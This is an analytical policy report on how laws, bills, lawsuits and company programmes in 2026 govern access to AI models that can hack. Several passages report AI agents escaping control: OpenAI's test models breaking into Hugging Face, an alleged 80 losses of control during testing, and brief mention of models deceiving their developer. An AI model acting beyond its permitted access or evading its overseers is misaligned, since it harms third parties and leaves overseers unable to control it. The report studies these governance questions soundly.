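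The wording of the promise therefore matters, and a company that drafts its own rule benefits from any vagueness in it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting on its own against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

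SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, would meet that threshold, but a ransomware attack that closes one hospital for a week probably wouldn't.

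SB 53's definition covers helping someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't cover a criminal who has a model write an exploit and then runs the attack himself, a misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI vet their customers to prevent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter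 than SB 53's, and set up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in 2026.

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add models that used fewer. The provider must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

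These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can make a provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It didn't have these powers in June 2026, when the EU had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. No fine is publicly known so far.

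A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. Companies may sign it to show that they comply, or show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk includes automated searches for vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. It also includes help that makes attacks easier for human criminals, which California's definition leaves out. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model it brings to market. The code lists limiting a model to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. The signatory still decides whether to use that safeguard and whom to vet, but it must justify its decision to a regulator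 that can overrule it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
| Hacking risk | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Much the same as California | Also help for human attackers, under the Code of Practice |
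| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support a federal law, according to LawAI (2026). In June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft on many aspects of AI. On July 23 they introduced its rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size:

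- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish a report on it and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the last three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, to assess its safety work continuously.

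The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes beyond SB 53 because a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework. But each framework would still describe the risk thresholds that the developer itself uses. A private verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier might conclude that a developer vetted its customers too loosely, but it couldn't block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

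The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill's conditions on this power would have changed the June dispute over Fable and Mythos, in which Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern and had no end date. Under the bill, the secretary would have to state the basis for an emergency order and what the developer must do to get it lifted. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

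No federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, however, because he relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models. A future secretary could cite that danger again and argue that it is separate from imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill covers hacking more fully than SB 53 does, since it includes help with a "cyber weapon". But it is unclear how it would treat abilities that open-weight models already have. One clause counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that anything GLM-5.3 will do for someone who downloads it is exempt. Another clause exempts publicly accessible information only if it comes from somewhere other than a foundation model, which suggests the opposite. Under the second reading, developers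 couldn't justify a release by showing that a Chinese model does the same, as they could on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

The July text also sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching a framework, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* compares the same penalty in an earlier draft with state laws, which cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. In exchange, the July text would stop states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were among the laws it targeted.

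On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would no longer override stricter state laws. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte, who had hoped for a committee hearing in November, has not formally joined the new version.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

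Two stronger proposals appeared within weeks of the midterm elections. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the other two bills and concludes that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

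The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft, but haven't introduced the bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies sell them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

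| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The government, which must approve each release | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and the secretary doesn't block it |
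| Progress by December 4, 2026 | July version in a House committee, revised version only in outline | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Discussion draft |

None of the three bills, as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, would set rules on which customers may use a model. But control over a release can easily become control over access, because an official who can refuse a public release can also offer to approve a release to 20 companies. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6 in June. It could happen only in an emergency under the FRONTIER Act, but with every advanced model under the MONITOR Act, unless the law limited the conditions that officials may attach to an approval.

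The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Hugging Face could presumably claim its losses without proving that anyone meant to attack it. This would give developers a financial reason to contain models during tests. The rule wouldn't help a company attacked by a developer's paying customer if the model did just what the customer wanted.

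Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage. If the new Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028.

A fourth bill is closest to the executive order of June 2. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model's hacking and weapons-related abilities, and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the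 developer could release the model, a protection that the voluntary process lacks.

### How the texts would treat the Hugging Face break-in

The best-known failure of 2026 was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it as a loss of control. It might have had to report it if the models had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, drops the injury condition, so OpenAI would have had to report any loss of control.

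The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the break-in that OpenAI disclosed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after the disclosure. It would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. SAFE's evaluators, who would test models before internal use, would have had the best chance of noticing the faulty enclosure beforehand.

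### Using older law in the meantime

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies under existing law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, which reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

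The commission relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Deception, such as breaking a public promise, is the simpler charge. A practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Neither charge fits a dispute over access well. A company that tells small hospitals plainly that they don't qualify for its strongest model hasn't deceived them, and the commission would struggle to show that the refusal was unfair.

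California went further on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The state had opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena, which it says OpenAI answered with little more than public material. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has yet examined the allegations.

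News reports describe two legal grounds, neither of them SB 53:

- **Public nuisance.** This old doctrine covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, such as polluting a river. Local governments in California have used it against makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk.
- **The Unfair Competition Law.** It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI promised strict controls over its tests and didn't have them.

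The second ground looks stronger, since OpenAI's assurances are on record and the models did get out. To win on nuisance, the state has to show a danger to the public, but the victims it can name are particular organisations. OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed, because it has tightened its testing since July. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

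California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the state could try to count every customer it says the company misled. The other remedies Bonta wants matter more. He is asking a judge to order monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. Such an order would let a court oversee how OpenAI tests models that can hack, but OpenAI would still decide who gets GPT-6 Cyber.

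### For and against mandatory approval

Supporters of approval before release point out that companies can abandon voluntary arrangements. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation but wanted a legal requirement that covers all of them. Gottheimer adds that outside testers have neither the staff nor the security clearances to replace government reviews. His point is persuasive for hacking, because the NSA can't share what it knows about foreign spies with most private firms.

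The case for review before release is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them. If an American developer planned to publish a model as capable as Mythos, a regulator's only chance to object would come before release.

Opponents reply that nobody knows how to run the test. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed private verifiers, argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI had proposed relied on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* concludes that government should set the standards for verifiers and intervene only when a risk is imminent.

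This objection is weaker for hacking than for most other dangers, because testers already have simulated company networks and sets of real browser flaws, and their results broadly agree on which models are ahead. But these tests can't measure whether a release would do more harm than good. A model that takes over a simulated network in every attempt might still be worth releasing to 500 hospitals. An approval regime would leave that judgement to officials, while FRONTIER would leave most of it to private verifiers.

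Delay is a more serious drawback. A review under Gottheimer's bill could last 60 days, twice as long as the voluntary one, and could use up twice as much of the defenders' lead over open models. Officials could reduce the loss by letting hospitals, software makers and others who repair flaws use the model during the review. A U.S. approval requirement also wouldn't bind Z.ai, which would keep releasing models on Beijing's schedule.

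An approval requirement would also give an administration a new way to punish a company it dislikes, which is a reasonable fear after the Pentagon dispute. Published criteria and a right to sue would help, though a lawsuit could easily last longer than a model's lead over its competitors. A rule like Gottheimer's, which treats no response from the government as permission, protects developers better against delay, but not against a quick refusal.

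Many in the industry want one national rulebook above all. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) considers much weaker than FRONTIER in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The three main rival bills in Congress have moved away from a single rulebook, and none now overrides stricter state laws.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report of December 4, found no clear consensus among them on the core ideas for a final bill. President Trump has dismissed calls from AI executives for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's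 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter.

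## How a market of a few developers shapes later rules

The table compares how the ten cases so far settled who may use hacking tools and models.

| Case | Who decided | Authority | Published criteria | Appeal | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools before AI | Fortra chose buyers, governments licensed exports | Contract and export law | General for Fortra, detailed for exports | To the agency, for export licences | Pirated copies and free tools |
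| Terms of service | Each provider | Contract | Yes | To the provider | False accounts, stolen keys, resellers |
| Pentagon dispute | Department of War | Procurement law | In statute, but courts disagreed about the meaning | Federal courts | The department could buy models without Anthropic's limits |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Ownership and contract | Brief from June, detailed from October | None outside Anthropic | Uninvited users got in through a contractor |
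| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Ownership and contract | Partly | None in August for people who failed verification | Approved users can run requests for others |
| June export order | Commerce Department | Export law, on a disputed reading | No | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Few, because Anthropic switched the models off |
| Federal review | NSA, White House and Commerce Department | Executive order without power to compel | No | None in the order | Developers may decline, at some risk |
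| Cryptography findings | OpenAI, Anthropic and the NSA | Ownership of the research, and an official request | No | None | Others may find the same weaknesses |
| Open-weight models | The developer, then anyone with a copy | Licence | Yes | Not needed | Ignoring the licence |
| Statutes | California, New York and the EU | Legislation | Yes | Courts | Few for large developers, but the laws don't choose users |

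In these cases, companies or executive officials, not legislatures, decided who could use a model that can hack, and the people they refused could rarely appeal to anyone else. Courts examined a decision in detail only in the Pentagon dispute, where two courts disagreed after about half a year. The cases differ most in how well the decisions limited access. Anthropic could switch off Fable worldwide in one evening, but nobody could recall Cobalt Strike or GLM-5.3.

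OpenAI or Anthropic was a main party in most of these cases, including the terms of service and the federal review, where the table doesn't name them. If lawmakers and customers build on arrangements that suit those two companies, the arrangements may survive even after the market changes, which economists call path dependence.

### How few is a few?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the usual measure of market concentration. It adds up the squares of every company's market share in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four companies with equal shares score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

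Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the use of frontier models scores about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, roughly what nine equal companies would score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in the three years to early 2026. Over that period OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies still had about 81% of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classes a score of 2,086 as moderate concentration, which is consistent with the US antitrust agencies' older threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The score counts as high under their current threshold.

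Neither figure describes the market for models that are very good at hacking. Akimitsu argues that the index is informative only when it covers products that buyers can't easily replace. A company that wants help building an exploit can't use just any chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models for this in autumn 2026, and Z.ai's open model was several months behind. A market split equally between two companies would score 5,000. It is therefore fair to describe the hacking market as one of a few developers, even if the wider market is becoming more competitive.

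Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, considers the wider market healthy. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their frequent new releases. Asked whether four or five big laboratories were enough, he declined to give a number.

### Control through a few hosts

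Police had to deal with 129 internet providers in 27 countries to act against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Lutnick wrote to only one company to restrict Fable and Mythos, the NSA sent its request about cryptography research to two, and six signed the September accord. Officials who can get results by dealing with so few companies have less reason to ask Congress for a statute, with its hearings, published criteria and rights of appeal.

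The arrangement also gives officials a strong bargaining position, as Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Without a common standard for access, each developer negotiates with the government alone. A company that the Pentagon has just designated a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Hurel calls this capture, meaning that a government can shape what a company sells. Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a close relationship with the government may win them contracts and keep rivals out.

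If governments tend to intervene where control is easy, they should intervene even more in markets with fewer suppliers, and they do so with chips. By Akimitsu's figures, one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one performs almost 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, giving these markets concentration scores of 10,000 and 8,100. Washington has restricted chip exports for years, and in November it used a licence on chip shipments to limit what Chinese companies could rent abroad. However, governments also regard chips as strategically important for other reasons, so the pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

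California is the best counterexample. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, so officials could have relied on private talks with a few executives, but the state legislated instead. The European Union also wrote a statute. Washington's approach may depend more on its legal powers than on the small number of companies. Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with penalties under export law, and the NSA can share secrets, but a state governor can do neither. If so, Washington would still prefer letters and requests if there were twenty frontier developers.

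### When company documents become law

Legislators who want to regulate a new industry often start from what its leading companies already do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before any of the AI laws discussed here applied. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, because they would avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that large technology companies often promote their internal practices as "best practices"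 that poorer competitors will struggle to meet.

Later events fit this account. SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework, which makes a practice of the leading companies a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice lists vetted access as a possible safeguard, a practice RUSI traces to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first. The industry's own forum published a severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to Anthropic's, before any agency had one.

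The resemblance doesn't show that the companies got rules that serve them at the public's expense. Wei and his co-authors define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so influence alone isn't capture. In 2023 and 2024, the companies' frameworks were among the few detailed documents on the subject, and a legislator who ignored them would have had little else to start from.

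It is also unclear whether these laws keep competitors out. Most duties under SB 53 apply only to developers with large revenues, so a start-up doesn't have to meet them. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the cost of "billion-dollar training runs".

A company also loses some control over its document once the law refers to it. OpenAI wrote the safety framework that the Midas Project later accused it of breaching, and under SB 53 such an accusation can lead to a penalty. In Europe a regulator can overrule the company's choice of safeguards. Company documents are likely to have more influence where no such regulator exists, as with the outside audits promised in the September accord. The signers are coordinating the audits through their own forum, and their choices this winter could become the starting point for any later law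 on AI audits.

### What early access was worth

Members of Project Glasswing could search their code with Mythos Preview months before most other organisations. Chinese-owned software makers could never join because Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies, so they can serve as a comparison group. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, using public records of about 177,000 flaws from January 2024 to October 2026.

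After the launch, the companies with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as expected from the Chinese firms' trend, or about 36 extra per company per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix what they found. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Attackers apparently hadn't found the extra flaws, so fixing them may prevent later attacks, though no reduction in attacks is visible yet.

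These estimates probably overstate what the model alone contributed. The partners also received large usage credits, and Anthropic chose companies with strong security teams. The Chinese firms named in the study were much smaller, and Chinese law restricts how researchers share flaws. Mosk looked for signs that Chinese disclosure had become stricter around the launch and found none. Even so, the comparison shows that the whole package a member received was evidently worth a lot.

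Independent researchers had no access to the model, but the companies whose code they searched did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams outside the member companies. He estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other code rather than quit. Some of the fall in reports on the members' code may continue a trend from 2025. The fall was only about one flaw every two years, even for researchers who had specialised in that code. The study doesn't measure researchers' income, which may have fallen if big companies pay the best bounties.

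The move had a side benefit, since outside researchers now spend more time on software that no member was checking. But fewer independent people look at the members' code, so if Mythos systematically misses some type of flaw, outsiders are less likely to catch it.

### Security companies and competition law

For companies that sell security products, access affects their business as well as their own safety. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell sharply in March because of a report that Anthropic was testing Mythos. Both companies were launch partners within the first two weeks of April. Axios reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were "scrambling" to get frontier models into their products. No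 published sales figures yet show whether companies with access took customers from competitors without it.

Madhavi Singh argues on ProMarket, a competition-policy site, that the project might break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. She gives the example of Google, which can use Mythos to secure its browser while companies with competing products cannot. CrowdStrike has the same advantage over smaller security firms. She also worries that members who share technical information and best practices could start to behave alike commercially, and that their practices could become standards that newcomers have to meet.

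Section 1 requires an agreement between companies, and a single company is generally free to choose its customers. Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself. A Section 1 case would be stronger if the members had agreed among themselves to keep competitors out, but no public evidence shows that they did. American antitrust authorities have also said that companies may share information about cybersecurity, as experts pointed out in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Singh's remedy, a Justice Department review, is modest and would have helped everyone. The department can review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge it, as it did quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic. Such a review could have set limits on what the members shared and how long they had the model to themselves. No antitrust case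 against the project is publicly known.

Members might want to keep others out to protect their lead, and they also have an incentive to stay with Anthropic. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how the experience a business gains from adapting one developer's model makes the next model in the same family cheaper to adapt. A bank that has spent six months connecting Mythos to its repair process would lose part of that work if it switched to GPT-6 Cyber. If many members have done similar work, Anthropic's rules become harder to replace, because any other scheme would disrupt the members who have put in the most work.

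So far, access has instead widened quickly. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and in October anyone could apply for access to newer Mythos models. Outside pressure contributed. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had loosened its secrecy terms to let members share findings outside the programme, after lawmakers and others complained that the terms disadvantaged smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Amodei that no contract should stop anyone "from warning others".

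The rules still give early members some advantages. They entered Anthropic's top tier without a new review, while newcomers have to prove themselves in ways that favour established firms. A testing firm can, for example, show Anthropic a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A new firm that takes this route has to find flaws without the model, while its established competitors already use the model to find them.

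### Companies with access to officials

According to Insurance Journal, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, personally told President Trump that he objected to the 90-day review in the draft executive order, and Trump cancelled a signing planned for late May. Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying their releases. Hurel asks whether 30 days is the minimum for a proper review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". No official has publicly explained why 30 days is enough or why 90 was necessary.

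Most of the experts whom Wei and his co-authors interviewed worried about this kind of outcome, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the more familiar theory that big companies seek strict rules to keep out small ones. In 13 interviews, experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, as an important channel of influence. The paper also cites a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. But most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews predate the events of 2026, and the researchers deliberately excluded anyone employed by a developer of general-purpose models.

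*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. It found 249 instances that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation and contested readings of existing law. The count shows that these tactics are common in coverage of big political events, where lobbying is most likely to be news, but it doesn't measure how often they worked.

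In 2026 several attempts by AI developers to shape the rules failed. Amodei wanted mandatory review of open models, but the White House exempted them. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing and got a voluntary process. In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree to slow AI development for safety. Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few companies would be writing the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety. By October, companies had taken the request to Congress and regulators, and the administration had called it "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

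These outcomes fit the interviewees' expectations better than the familiar theory. Industry's allies got a shorter review, while requests for stricter rules on rivals or permission to coordinate mostly failed. The government can more easily grant a request that removes an obligation at no expense to itself than one that creates a new power, so the pattern may reflect this administration's dislike of regulation as much as lobbying. Access to officials also did not protect Anthropic, which went from negotiating with the Pentagon to being designated a supply chain risk in a few weeks.

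Secrecy gives large companies a more lasting advantage, because they have read the federal review framework and their smaller competitors haven't. Officials also depend on developers for much of what they know about unreleased models. The Next Web reported in June that most outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview when it was new and couldn't check Anthropic's claims, though government institutes did test it. Regulators who depend on a company for information can overrule it, but they will often have to rely on its account of the consequences.

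### How quickly the arrangement can change

The export order is strong evidence against the idea that early private rules are hard to change. Anthropic had spent two months choosing members and writing criteria, and Lutnick's letter overrode all of it within hours. But the order lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic then went back to choosing its customers, with American officials now involved in decisions about the top tier.

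Open models are a bigger threat to the system because they reduce the number of people who need permission. Early leads in the open-model market can also disappear quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their early dominance, while developers outside the top 20 had increased their share from about 20% to more than 50%. On July 24, 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups published a letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. Many of the signers sell or publish such models, but their point gained support a month later, when GLM-5.3 gave defenders something they would otherwise have had to request from Anthropic or OpenAI.

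But OpenAI and Anthropic can still vet customers for each stronger model, and customers they have already approved will probably get it first. This system for allocating early access will last as long as a lead of several months remains.

Public alarm can also change politics quickly. An administration that disliked regulation began drafting a review of AI models within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Concern rose again in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The White House accord came that same month. Alarm made the government act sooner, but both times it responded with voluntary arrangements that it worked out with the largest developers, so the same few companies still had a large part in deciding what it did.

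This may change when Congress acts, since its members answer to voters with no stake in Project Glasswing. A law would be harder to reverse than a letter, so its assumptions about the market would last longer. For example, a bill that defines a large developer by its spending on training could miss a company that reaches the same abilities for less money.

### Who should allocate access?

To compare the proposals, suppose a five-person company looks after the computers of twenty rural clinics. It wants a model that can build exploits so that it can show the clinics which of their old machines are vulnerable.

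Under Anthropic's current rules, the company needs Red Team Access, which it may not get if only one of its five people is a certified tester. It then needs separate approval to do this work for clients. While it waits, it may receive the lower tier, which doesn't cover exploit building.

| Who would allocate access | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They know the model and can cut off a user at once | They judge their own mistakes and have commercial interests |
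| A federal programme | Knowledge of threats, and money for defenders who lack it | Political favour, and little help for foreigners |
| An independent body | No product to sell | It would need staff, funding and the developers' cooperation |
| Anyone, under open criteria with an appeal | Applicants can see and challenge a decision | It is slower, and impostors can study the criteria |

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make the strongest case for a federal programme in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They think developers focus too much on who may use a model and too little on whether anyone can use it well. A hospital can't stop its machines for every software repair, and Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want an interagency task force to find the most important uses. They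 also want the White House to negotiate long-term agreements with developers that reserve access to both cheap models and the strongest ones for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The government would also use AI to repair its custom software, which no commercial vendor will fix.

This goes further than IAPS's earlier memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, in which developers chose whether to promote, manage or deny access and the government supported them, for example by testing models and funding research. The newer plan could help the five-person company more than Anthropic's forms do, because the clinics count as critical infrastructure and the programme could pay for the work. But officials would have to choose which clinics came first, and the dispute with Anthropic shows how an administration can treat a company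 it dislikes. The plan is also designed for the United States. For allies, *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that producer countries put their controls into legislation and build institutions to enforce them, instead of acting by sudden order.

An independent body would avoid both the developer's commercial interest and the administration's politics. Anthropic has suggested one for Project Glasswing. An analyst quoted by IT Brew asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be in charge of such partnerships, since public agencies and industry already had ways of working together on security. But a single body might not stay independent for long. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would attract pressure from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) therefore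 prefers several partly independent centres that watch each other, including the laboratories, government buyers and large investors, each with its own way of objecting. This makes capture harder, but the five-person company would still need a single place to apply.

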